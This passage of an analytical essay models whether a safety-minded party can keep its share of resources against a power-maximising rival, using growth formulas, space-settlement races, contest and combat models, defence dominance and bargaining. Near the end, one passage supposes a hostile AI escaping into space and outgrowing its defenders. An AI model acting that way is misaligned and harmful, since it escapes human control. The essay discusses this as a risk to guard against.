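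They also disagreed about the cost of keeping people alive. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of world output. Another commenter objected that maintaining today's standard of living would take closer to 100%, although growth would reduce that fraction. In the formula above, x = 1% does the careful party almost no harm, whereas x = 100% leaves it nothing to reinvest, so it never grows. If AI first raised output tenfold, today's living standards would cost about 10% of output, and the careful party would end up with 47.4% of the total. The careful party could therefore afford full support for everyone soon after the first gains from automation, but not before.

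The same commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a human for $5,000 and five AI workers for $5,000, while the other employs ten AI workers. Investors would prefer the second. Greenblatt accepted that people might all lose their jobs, but said this wasn't his point. Carlsmith's distinction between labour and values explains why. A company that has to employ humans is at a large disadvantage, but a company that humans merely own may not be.

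One of the paper's authors was unsure whether even perfectly loyal AI representatives would save their owners. He compared people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest near a human city. Some humans faithfully represent the monkeys, but others are busy getting rich. Companies and governments keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, until even monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent. This is a good objection to the assumption that support for people will stay cheap. If land and energy prices rise as fast as the economy grows, so does the cost of living, and we are in the bottom row of the table. But owners of land and energy would gain from the same rise, so the danger is greatest for people who own nothing, or whose property others can tax or seize.

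People might also lose influence by ignoring good advice. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter applied Christiano's argument about saving to this problem. On this view, people who listen to their AI advisers can keep their influence even as others lose theirs. If only 1% listen, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold. The commenter regarded this as a one-time loss and hoped that those who listened would help the rest. A hundredfold loss would still be large, even if it never got worse.

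### What could stop competition from choosing values

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or become farmers. Hunter-gatherers couldn't have followed Shulman's advice, because competing would have required them to give up the way of life they stood to lose.

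Assadi describes three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are competitive but harmful. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s, for example, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving one spot along each day. Finally, a strong defensive advantage would let communities ignore competitive pressure, since a more efficient neighbour couldn't conquer them.

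If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these three conditions, it is at least as likely as all three being absent. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, should put the risk at 12.5% or more. To get it below 1%, they would have to give each condition a chance of about 80%. The conditions must also last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have covered only a tiny part of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

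Shulman challenges the premise of this calculation. If an actor can compete at full strength and keep its values for later, competition can continue without determining which values survive. Assadi himself gives reasons to think AI could preserve values for a very long time. AI systems needn't age or die, they can use error correction, and their owners may be able to restore an earlier version if their goals drift. But this protects only values the actor can postpone acting on. An actor that refuses to deceive or exploit others during the competition still needs one of Assadi's three conditions to hold, or a rival with similar scruples.

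The conditions are not equally useful against actors with power-maximising values. A voluntary agreement won't restrain these actors, because restraint could give them nothing they want, so other parties would have to be strong enough to impose restraint on them. A defensive advantage doesn't need the rival's consent, but it protects only what the careful party has already reached.

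## Who reaches distant resources first

Once nearby resources run out, each party's gains depend on how fast it travels and when it sets off. With a 1% handicap, the careful party can then lose 3% of its portion if the two are not racing for the same galaxies, or practically all of it if they are.

### From exponential growth to the cube of time

A party that expands in all directions at a constant speed v reaches everything within a distance vt by time t. Its resources grow with the volume of that sphere, which is proportional to t³, so its growth rate is 3/t and falls over time. After 1,000 years of expansion the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. Since nothing travels faster than light, every economy eventually runs into this limit. An economy that doubles every year would outgrow its expanding sphere after little more than four years, and one that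 grows at 5% a year would do so after 60.

If each party has its own region to expand into, a party that travels at a fraction k of its rival's speed always has k³ times its rival's volume under this kind of growth. Under exponential growth, the slower party would keep falling further behind in relative terms. A late start also matters less over time: a party that sets off a year late has 73% of its rival's volume after ten years and 99.7% after a thousand, whereas exponential growth would preserve the original ratio forever.

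### Delay without a rival

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10^13 stars, and that each could power computers performing 10^42 operations a second. If simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations a second, about 10^29 potential lives are lost for every second of delay.

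Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though the argument seems to favor haste. Like Christiano, he thought a few decades hardly matter on an astronomical timescale. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Delay also permanently reduces the number of galaxies an actor can reach, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the present limit at 16.5 billion light years, which encloses about 20 billion galaxies. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light). Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

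By Ord's estimate, the reachable sphere loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies. It takes 50 million years to lose 1% and a billion to lose 20%. If a 10% handicap delays a ten-year project by a year, a civilisation with no rival loses a five-billionth of what it could have reached. Ord points out that the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the civilisation's chance of success by even that much.

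These figures assume that the density of dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. If the expansion stopped accelerating, no galaxy would be permanently out of reach. A lone civilisation would then lose even less by delaying, but this would also remove the limit Shulman relied on to argue that tiny differences in speed don't matter.

### Where the slower party is first

Suppose the careful party has a rival, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. The rival travels at speed v and the careful party at kv. They start at the same moment, a distance d apart.

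In the direction of the rival, the two meet after the careful party has covered dk/(1 + k), a little under half the distance between them. In the opposite direction, the rival has an extra distance d to cover, and it catches up when the careful party has travelled dk/(1 − k). The points that both reach at the same moment form a sphere, and these two meeting places are at opposite ends of it. The two distances therefore add up to its diameter, which makes its radius

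dk / (1 − k²).

The careful party reaches resources first only inside this ball, whose radius is about 50d when k is 0.99 and 4.7d when k is 0.9. The rival gets everything outside it, including distant resources on the careful party's far side.

| Starting points | Radius of the ball if 1% slower | Radius of the ball if 10% slower |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 630,000 km | 60,000 km |
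| Neighbouring stars, 4.2 light years apart | 210 light years | 20 light years |
| The Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years apart | 124 million light years | 12 million light years |

The winner-take-all model fits two parties that start on Earth almost perfectly. If the careful party were 1% slower, it might reach the Moon first, provided the Moon happened to be on its side of the Earth, but it would not be first to anything further away. For the region it reaches first to be as large as the reachable universe, the two parties would have to start about 330 million light years apart if it were 1% slower, or 3.5 billion if it were 10% slower. Distances that large are possible between alien civilisations but not between factions of humanity.

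The formula also works in an expanding universe if we measure distances on a map of where the galaxies are today. Ord shows that a probe travelling at a constant fraction of light speed covers that same fraction of the distance light would cover on this map.

A late start at equal speed has a different effect. If both parties travel at nearly the speed of light and the careful party launches later by more than the light-travel time between the starting points, it is first nowhere, because the rival's probes have already passed its starting point. With a shorter delay, its share of distant space is

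(1 − delay / light-travel time) / 2.

If the careful party starts from a neighbouring star 4.2 light years away, it keeps 48.8% of the distant resources after a five-week delay and 38% after a one-year delay. If both parties launch from the Solar System, the careful party loses everything after either delay, because both delays are much longer than the time light takes to travel between them. Light crosses the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds and gets from Earth to Neptune in about four hours.

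If a treaty divided the sky between them, they would no longer be racing. The careful party would reach k times as far in its half as its rival did in the other, so it would keep k³ of its half's volume, which is 97% with a 1% speed handicap and 73% with a 10% handicap. For each year it started late, it would again lose only one part in 5 billion.

### Making up for a late start

Over long distances, a slight advantage in speed makes up for a late start. In *Space races* (2018), Anders Sandberg compares a probe that leaves now at speed v1 with one that leaves after a delay at a higher speed v2. The later probe reaches a target at distance L first if L(1/v1 − 1/v2) is greater than the delay. Over a billion light years, at speeds near that of light, a speed advantage of one part in a billion makes up for a one-year delay. If the careful party spends an extra year on safety and ends up with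 slightly better engines, it can still reach most of the reachable universe first.

A less efficient party will probably have slower probes as well. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups with different resources start from the same place and each can see the other's plans. The richer group sends probes of the same mass to the same targets and uses its surplus to make them faster, so it gets everything. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets and send faster probes there, but the richer group would see this and do the same.

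Under Sandberg's formulas, a party with less mass launches the same probes at a lower speed. If a party makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Suppose the rival uses half its mass for probes, which then travel at 86.6% of light speed. If a careful party launches the same probes with 10% less total mass, they reach 83.1% of light speed, which is 4% slower. With 1% less mass, they are about 0.3% slower. If the probes make up only a tenth of the rival's mass, having 10% less mass slows the careful party's probes by just 0.12%. Even that difference would let the rival reach all the distant resources first if both parties launched from Earth at the same time.

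The careful party's best hope is that both sides reach the same maximum speed. At high enough speeds, a collision with a dust grain destroys a probe, and interstellar gas hits it like a beam of radiation. Once these dangers rule out going any faster, extra resources no longer make probes faster. Sandberg expects the groups to gamble at that point by launching extra probes and hoping that the other side's fail on the way. If every probe had the same chance of winning, a party with 10% fewer probes than the other side would win 47.4% of the time, as on the proportional curve.

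A weaker group can also overtake a careless leader. In one of Sandberg's examples, the leader heads straight for a target 200 light years away at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The other group can reach only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years. If it first gathers resources from nearby systems and then travels to the target faster, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to gather for at least 7 years to collect enough, but no more than 40, or the leader's head start becomes too large. Sandberg notes that this works only because the leader mistakenly left the nearby resources unclaimed.

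### Enough probes for every galaxy

The ball formula assumes the rival has enough probes to go everywhere. If the rival had too few, the careful party could take whatever was left. Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that probes would not be scarce. They imagine taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors would power the mining for the next, so the planet would be gone in about 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

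The swarm would then launch self-copying machines weighing 30 grams, each on a rocket that slows it down on arrival. With fusion rockets and a launch speed of 80% of light speed, sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies would take about six hours of the Sun's output. If each machine weighed 500 tonnes, the launch would take 11,400 years, still very short compared with the journey. Once in its new galaxy, each machine would build launchers and send probes to the stars there. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three such stages would be enough to settle every reachable star.

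Suppose both parties follow this plan and launch from the Solar System at the same speed, but the careful party has 10% less power and needs six hours and 40 minutes to its rival's six. If each sends probes to the galaxies in a random order, the careful party's probe leaves first for 45% of them. With a 1% handicap, the figure is 49.5%. But if the rival finds out the order beforehand, it can copy the list, work through it faster and be first everywhere. So secrecy alone can turn a winner-take-all race into one where the careful party's loss is proportional to its handicap. Sandberg likewise expects hidden information and randomised strategies to be important.

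The k³ rule for a divided sky understates the loss from launching slower probes if they coast between galaxies, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows them down. In Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes launched at 80% of light speed reach only 18% as many galaxies as those launched at 99%, whereas the k³ rule gives 53%. Probes can avoid most of this loss by stopping to accelerate again. In a calculation Sandberg reports, one stop every billion years extends the range of the 80% probes by 60%.

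The ball formula depends on claims holding once someone has made them. Sandberg assumes they do because a defender could destroy its resources rather than let an invader have them. This is one argument for defence dominance. The formula also leaves out coordination, which is realistic once the probes are far enough away. S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that if a civilisation expands at more than about 26% of light speed, signals from most of its final volume can never reach home. Any agreement about who gets what therefore has to be made before the launch or carried by the probes.

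### Faster strains in a growing colony

Biologists can watch a race of this kind in a dish. When two strains of microbe spread outwards from the same spot, each occupies a sector of the colony, and the faster strain's sector gets wider. *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies* (2012) derives the shape of the boundary from arrival times. The slower strain grows straight outwards along a radius while the faster one grows along the boundary, and both must reach each point on it at the same time. If the faster strain's speed is 1 + s times the slower one's, the boundary turns through an angle of

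√((1 + s)² − 1) × ln(r/r0)

as the colony grows from radius r0 to r. This curve is a logarithmic spiral. According to the *Supplementary information for "Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies"* (2012), it fits the sectors that the experimenters observed in two species well.

The faster strain's two boundaries turn in opposite directions, so they eventually meet and enclose the slower strain. If each strain starts with half of the circle, this happens when the colony's radius has grown about 26-fold for a strain that is 10% slower, and about 61,000-fold for one that is 1% slower. The colony's growth protects the slower strain because, as *Survival Probabilities at Spherical Frontiers* (2014) explains, the faster strain advances sideways at a steady speed, but each step covers a smaller angle as the colony's edge gets longer. The paper also extends the result to three dimensions, where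 the sector becomes a cone with spiralling sides.

A slower strain of microbes lasts much longer in a dish than it would in a race between probes, because microbes have to grow around each other, while probes can fly straight past. If the careful party's probes are 1% slower, the rival's probes overtake it everywhere within about 100 times the starting distance. If settlers in space also had to go around each other's territory, and each party began with half of the Solar System out to the orbit of Neptune, the rival would enclose a careful party that was 1% slower about 30 light years from the Sun. To still be expanding at the edge of the reachable universe, the careful party would have to be less than about 0.13% slower.

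A fast competitor that appears later doesn't usually take everything. *Selective sweep probabilities in spatially expanding populations* finds that a mutant arising in a population that is already spreading seldom takes over completely, even with a strong advantage. When the mutant and the original population spread at constant speeds, more frequent mutation doesn't change the chance of a complete takeover. The first fast mutant has a smaller population to overtake, but its competitors also arise sooner, and the two effects cancel out.

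### Selection for speed

In the microbial experiments, each strain's speed is fixed. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modeled settlers whose values vary and who can choose how much of their resources to put into speed. In his model, a "seed" lands at an oasis such as a star, builds up resources and then launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to land at one takes it.

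Let G be the average number of new colonies that one colony founds in unoccupied space. G equals the resources the colony has for launching seeds, divided by the resources each seed requires and by the number of seeds needed for one to survive the journey. If G is above 1 at the frontier, some colonists can leave a little earlier or fly a little further and still replace themselves. Their descendants pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1 and nobody can go faster without dying out. A frontier colony then founds only one new colony on average, however many seeds it launches.

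A handicap compounds in this model. Suppose each careful colony spends a fraction ε of its launching resources on something else, such as the welfare of its inhabitants. If it keeps up with the frontier, it founds only 1 − ε new colonies on average, and after n generations its line shrinks to (1 − ε)^n of its original size. After 100 generations, a 1% handicap leaves 37% of the line, and a 10% handicap leaves 0.003%. If the colonists slow down instead, others take the oases before they arrive.

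The number of generations therefore matters a great deal. Sandberg points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations, while direct launches from the Solar System involve only a few. After three generations, the careful line would still have 97% of its original size with a 1% handicap and 73% with a 10% handicap. Armstrong and Sandberg's method of settlement would greatly weaken the selection Hanson describes.

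Hanson compares his frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The first settlers want only resources that support rapid growth, and those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of staying to build something lasting. Slower settlers with other preferences could follow and use what the first wave didn't want. Hanson notes that a second wave at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half its volume. If most of the valuable resources don't support rapid growth, coming second might not be such a disaster.

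The model applies only if settlers' values vary or change and settlers are free to act on them. Selection among such settlers favours power-maximising values, but it can't happen if every probe carries the same instructions unchanged. Hanson wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour.

### The race for the Solar System

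Before anyone can send probes to other galaxies, someone has to control enough of the Solar System to launch them. Davidson's article for Forethought describes capturing the Solar System's resources as a second way for one country to outgrow the world. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest might multiply its output a billionfold, if raw materials allowed. It would then have more than 99.9% of all resources in use and be well placed to claim everything beyond the Solar System.

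Part of Davidson's argument is that a temporary lead can become permanent even without a winner-take-all race, if space is divided purely in proportion to economic output. If accelerating growth temporarily gives a country 90% of world output, and it claims 90% of the Solar System during that time, others can no longer catch up with it.

Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the Solar System or more than 90%. A proportional division seems natural, particularly if other countries foresee that letting the leader take everything would leave them at its mercy. But the leader might persuade them to let it take more by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, or moving first might give it a large advantage.

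Under Hirshleifer's formula, a country with 60% of output gets more than 90% of the Solar System against a rival with 40% if the steepness m is above 5.4. At m = 5.4, a careful party that is equal to its rival except for a 1% handicap would still get 48.6%, and one with a 10% handicap would get 36%. So a race can give a country with 60% of output nearly everything and still be fairly mild for a party that starts almost level.

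Armstrong and Sandberg assume, in their plan for mining Mercury, that each square metre of collector supplies enough energy to make about 135 more every year, but that new collectors take five years to come into use. The swarm of collectors would then grow roughly 2.7-fold a year. If two parties mined the planet without interfering with each other, one that began with 60% of the collectors would end up with about 60% of the material. A party that began with as many collectors as the other would get about 47.5% if it started five weeks late, and about 27% if it started a year late.

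These shares depend on the parties leaving each other's mines and collectors alone for three decades. A party that began the race with nearly half of the world's output and was about to end up with 27% of the material would have both a motive and the means to interfere.

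## Fighting over resources

The side falling behind in a peaceful race may decide to fight because it has little to lose, or the leader may do so because it can take the rest. The careful party's handicap then reduces its fighting strength. Under Hirshleifer's ratio formula, a 10% handicap leaves the careful party with 47% of the prize when the steepness m is 1, and with almost nothing when m is large. The steepness depends on how the two sides fight and whether they fight once or repeatedly.

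### Ratios and differences

In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything at all. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic, because a victor has to find and extract the spoils, which is costly even when nobody resists. He proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts. If the careful party's effective effort is C and its rival's is R, the careful party gets

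1 / (1 + e^(k(R − C))),

where k measures how decisive a given difference is. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits wars in which the loser has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted.

The difference form has a drawback for the careful party, even though refuges seem to help it. Doubling both armies doubles the difference between them but leaves the ratio unchanged. The table uses k = 0.04, the value in Hirshleifer's examples.

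| Rival's effort | Share with a 1% handicap | Share with a 10% handicap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.0% | 40.1% |
| 1,000 | 40.1% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | practically 0% |

If k stayed the same while both economies grew, a handicap that hardly mattered at first would become fatal. But k might well fall as armies get larger, and nobody has measured it on anything like this scale.

The difference form also allows for peace. Under the ratio form, if both sides are disarmed, either can raise its share from 50% to 100% with the smallest possible effort, so disarmament never lasts. Under the difference form, a small effort raises a side's share only slightly, and neither side arms if the prize is worth no more than 4/k units of effort. If k is 0.04, two parties competing for a prize worth 100 units of effort to each would split it and put no effort into fighting.

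Wanting the prize less can be as harmful as fighting badly. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, the two sides fight equally well, but the prize is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units of effort and takes 93%. The other does best by giving up and keeping the 7% that the victor can't easily extract. Under the ratio form with m = 1, it would fight back and get 20%. A rival with power-maximising values could therefore take most of the prize from a careful party that fights just as efficiently but has other uses for its resources. Ewerhart and Sun extend the difference form to many players in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* and find that at most one player makes any effort when luck matters at least moderately.

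### Fighting to the end

The engineer Frederick Lanchester described how a small advantage can lead to total victory. Suppose every unit on each side destroys enemy units at the same constant rate. The larger side fires more shots, and the enemy's fire is also spread over more targets. If the rival has R units left and the careful party has C, then by Lanchester's square law, R² − C² stays constant throughout the battle.

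If 100 units fight 90 equal ones to the end, the smaller side loses all 90 and the larger side has √(100² − 90²), or about 44, left. Against 99 units, the larger side has only about 14 left. If both sides have 100 units but the careful party's units destroy enemies 10% more slowly, about 32 of the rival's units survive. If they are only 1% slower, 10 survive.

The careful party loses everything in all four cases, but the smaller its handicap, the more forces the rival loses in defeating it. A rival that loses 90% of its forces to beat an almost equal opponent may then be easy for a third party to defeat.

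The outcome also depends on everyone fighting at once. If the rival's 100 units arrive in two separate groups of 50, the careful party's 90 units destroy the first group with 75 left and the second with 56 left. Real battles are less predictable than Lanchester's equations imply, but extra strength may still matter most when the two sides are nearly equal. Hirshleifer cites T. N. Dupuy's study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the gains from extra strength generally rose until the two sides were close to equal. Parties separated by a 1% or 10% handicap are in that range.

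Lanchester's armies can't choose how much to commit. Economists study that choice with the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. It is the limiting case of the ratio form as m goes to infinity. The careful party can still win despite its handicap if both sides can afford to bid the full value of the prize and choose their bids in secret, because neither can then use a predictable bid. The rival bids at random. The careful party stays out with probability ε and otherwise also bids at random, so its chance of winning is (1 − ε)/2, which is 45% with a 10% handicap and 49.5% with a 1% handicap.

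On average, however, the careful party spends as much as it wins. The rival's expected profit is only a fraction ε of the prize, so with a 10% handicap the two sides together use up 90% of the prize's value fighting over it. If they can't hide their efforts, or if both commit everything they have, the careful party loses.

### When rivals can coexist

A single contest ends when somebody wins the prize, but rivals who fight over land, energy or factories can use their winnings to fight again. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, analysed this situation as anarchy, meaning that no higher authority controls who takes and holds what. He found that anarchy lasts only if fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns (m is low enough) and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it breaks down into something more formless or into an organised system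 such as a hierarchy.

A simple calculation shows where the limit on m comes from. Suppose both sides spend the same fraction of their resources on arms, and each round of fighting redivides all resources by the ratio form. If the careful party has r times as much as its rival before a round, it has ((1 − ε)r)^m times as much afterwards. When m is below 1, each round shrinks any imbalance left over from the one before, and the ratio settles at

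(1 − ε)^(m/(1 − m)).

When m is 1 or more, nothing stops the careful party's losses from building up, and its share falls to zero.

| Steepness m of each round | Lasting share with a 1% handicap | Lasting share with a 10% handicap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.9 | 47.7% | 27.9% |
| 0.99 | 27.0% | 0.003% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% |

So m = 1 gives the mild proportional curve when the parties fight once, but it ruins the careful party when they fight forever over the resources that fund their armies. The careful party's share still takes 28 rounds to drop to about 5% with a 10% handicap, and about 290 rounds with a 1% handicap.

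The careful party can defend itself better by spending more on arms. Suppose m is 0.9 and each side chooses the fraction of its resources that maximises its own lasting output, given the other's choice. With a 10% handicap, the careful party puts 84% of its resources into fighting and its rival puts in 79%. The careful party then holds 41% of all resources instead of 28%, but produces only 34% of the two sides' combined output. Together they spend about four fifths of all resources on fighting. Hirshleifer needs his condition about income because rivals who are balanced in strength may still have too little left to feed themselves.

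Equality is harder to maintain among more rivals. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models lineages that build up power, pass it on, and use it to win conflicts whose outcome depends on differences in power. Closely matched lineages push each other to keep investing in power, while those far behind or far ahead have less reason to invest. In small societies, this pressure to keep investing can preserve equality. Beyond a certain population, equality becomes unstable and power ends up with a few, even if gaining power is no easier for those who already have it.

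Papazyan's model is about domestic politics, but it suggests that a slightly handicapped party may be safer facing one equal rival than many. A small handicap should move the balance only a little where equality between two parties is stable, but even a tiny one may start a decline where equality is unstable.

### War between galaxies

The discussion so far assumes that attackers and defenders fight on equal terms. If holding a resource takes much less effort than seizing it, a small handicap matters far less. Under Lanchester's square law, 90 defenders can hold off 100 attackers if each defender is about 24% more effective than an attacker, and 99 defenders need an advantage of only about 2%. The term "defence dominance" usually means a much larger advantage than this.

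The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects such an advantage in wars between mature civilisations. His essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years apart. Each side controls the energy of a galaxy, has reached the limits of technology, and has resources within a factor of ten of the other's. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, goes through the three weapons Millidge considers.

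Lasers arrive without warning. If a civilisation could coordinate collectors around all its stars, it might focus 10^35 watts on a single planet, enough to blow up the Earth in milliseconds. But attackers 2.5 million light years away see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They can predict where a star will be after those 5 million years, but not where to find a habitat that keeps changing course at random.

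Projectiles travelling at nearly the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. If the launch is visible, the defenders have more than 250,000 years of warning before projectiles travelling at 90% of light speed arrive. They can make a projectile miss, without destroying it, by using a laser to push it slightly sideways. This takes far less energy than the attackers used to launch it.

Invasion fleets are even worse, because they have to slow down and their exhaust reveals their position. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that the ships must carry fuel for braking, which the attackers first have to accelerate too.

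Millidge concludes that the attacker would probably use more resources in such a war than it could gain. He makes exceptions for attackers who hate the other side for ideological reasons, and for young civilisations that haven't prepared. A prepared defender would take its stars apart and spread the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, which is somewhat less efficient than collecting starlight but leaves an attacker very little to aim at.

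*Colder Wars*, by contrast, argues that mutually assured destruction won't work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Millidge's defender has protection beyond the threat of retaliation, because it is dispersed enough for most of it to survive a first strike. But a civilisation that hasn't yet dispersed lacks this protection, and its neighbours may want to strike before it disperses.

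### How likely is defence dominance?

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk about whether good values can compete put the probability that defence is dominant in space at about 80%. The commenter therefore estimated that leaving actors with power-maximising values unrestrained would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation, though the restraint Carlsmith favoured would still be necessary wherever defence wasn't dominant or people weren't yet sure that it was.

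People in the thread argued briefly that whoever reaches a resource in space first can protect it by using a small fraction of it for defence, unless an attacker is willing to use far more. Their reason was that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people were about this.

The thread also includes a good counterargument, that the most efficient large structures may be easy targets because they can't dodge quickly enough. A party would then have to choose between using its resources efficiently and keeping them safe. If it gave up those structures for safety, it would lose efficiency even if nobody ever attacked.

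An attacker might also be able to destroy far more than it could conquer by starting chain reactions that set off supernovae or collapse planets and stars into black holes. This ability would matter less to a rival that wants to use what it captures than to one that gains simply by denying resources to others.

The step from 80% to 20% also assumes that power-maximisers destroy nearly everything when defence isn't dominant and do no damage when it is. The first assumption may be too pessimistic, since a careful party could still win some of the wars. The second leaves out whatever power-maximisers settle first, which defence dominance would protect too.

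### Vacuum decay

The most extreme chain reaction is vacuum decay. Our vacuum, the state of the fields that fill empty space, may be only a local energy minimum, like a hollow partway down a hillside. If some region reached a lower-energy state, the energy released would drive a bubble of that state outwards at almost the speed of light, destroying everything in its path.

The commenter who gave the 80% estimate excluded vacuum decay from it, because nobody gains resources that way, and guessed a 40% chance that some civilisation could cause it. The essay *Destroying the universe* puts the chance at about 25%. It estimates that triggering decay through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, would take less than a kilojoule. But a huge number of Higgs particles would have to converge in a coordinated wave, and no known interaction offers a practical way to arrange this. The essay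 gives this route and another through tiny black holes a combined chance of about 10%, and adds 16% for unknown effects of quantum gravity.

Physicists disagree even more widely. *Vacuum Decay* reports a survey of 20 experts, who on average gave a 46% probability that our vacuum could decay. Assuming that it could, they gave an average probability of 19% that sufficiently advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay. Multiplying these averages gives about 9%, but the experts were sharply split on the second question, with 11 of the 20 answering 0% and five answering 90% or more. Many of the sceptics argued that natural processes would already have triggered decay.

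Defences around a galaxy are useless against such a bubble. Apart from the universal policing that Greenblatt had in mind, the only protection is to be beyond the bubble's reach. *Destroying the universe* includes a model in which settlers spread at the speed of light and some of the galaxies they settle immediately trigger decay. The expansion of the universe keeps each bubble from reaching everything. About 64% of settled galaxies survive if there are 10 triggers on average, and about 12% if there are 100. The survivors are mostly at the frontier, where bubbles that start further back can't catch up. If settlers travel more slowly than the bubbles, the bubbles can reach the frontier too, and almost nothing survives when there are many triggers. Even a careful party with its own half of the sky would therefore have reason to regret being slower.

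### Keeping a share and getting one

Defence dominance makes it easier to keep resources, but a party has to reach them first. Wiblin likewise concludes from Millidge's analysis that the long-run division of the universe depends almost entirely on a fairly short period of settlement. If two parties launch from Earth and the careful party's probes are 1% slower, its rival reaches nearly everything first, and strong defences make that loss permanent.

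Suppose there is an 80% chance that defence is dominant, in which case the careful party keeps its whole share, and that otherwise it loses everything. If it finishes the settlement period with 47.4% of all resources, its expected share is 38%. If a 10% handicap on growth has already reduced its holdings to 4.8%, its expected share is 3.8%. If defence were certain to be dominant, these expected shares would rise only to 47.4% and 4.8%.

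A party also cannot rely on defence alone while its rival expands. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that the institutions in charge of a defensive AI, such as armies, companies or police forces, might have no mandate to settle space. A hostile AI that escaped there could use whatever it found, and since nearly all of the Sun's energy misses the Earth, it might eventually command far more energy than the defenders. Millidge's argument, which assumes that the two sides are within a factor of ten of each other, would then no longer apply.

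Distance also protects a party much less at the beginning, when its rival is nearby. For example, suppose a habitat near the Earth can change its speed by one centimetre per second every second. If the attacker's laser is near Neptune, light from the habitat takes about eight hours to reach the attacker and the beam to come back, and in that time the habitat can move about 4,000 kilometres from its expected position. If the laser is on the Moon, the round trip takes less than three seconds, and the habitat can move about three centimetres.

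## Dividing resources by agreement

A party that would probably lose a war can still get a share by agreement, because its rival would also lose something by fighting. For the political scientist James Fearon, the central puzzle about war is why two sides fight when both would do better to agree on a division beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) points out that fighting always destroys something of value, which the two sides could keep by agreeing.

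### Splitting the savings

Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the prize, the winner would take the rest, and the careful party would have only a 10% chance of winning. The careful party could then expect 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of the original prize from a war, and its rival could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. These amounts are the disagreement point, which is what each party can expect if bargaining fails. They add up to 0.80, and the parties would save the other 0.20 by not fighting.

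The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the careful party gets x, that product is

(x − 0.08)(1 − x − 0.72) = (x − 0.08)(0.28 − x),

which is largest halfway between 0.08 and 0.28. The careful party gets 0.18 and its rival gets 0.82, so each gains half of the savings. A contest that would have left the careful party with nothing nine times out of ten becomes a certain 18%.

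Any division that gives the careful party between 8% and 28% leaves both sides at least as well off as a war would, so real bargaining needn't end in an equal split. In the basic model of *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps all the savings. The careful party would get 28% if it made the offer and 8% if its rival did.

Aversion to the risk of war also weakens a bargainer. Suppose the careful party's satisfaction rises only with the square root of its resources, while its rival cares only about its average outcome. Nash's rule then gives the careful party 11% instead of 18%, because it would accept much less to avoid the gamble of war.

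If the careful party's chance of winning is p and war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, Nash's rule gives a careful party that doesn't mind risk a share of

s = (1 − d)p + d/2.

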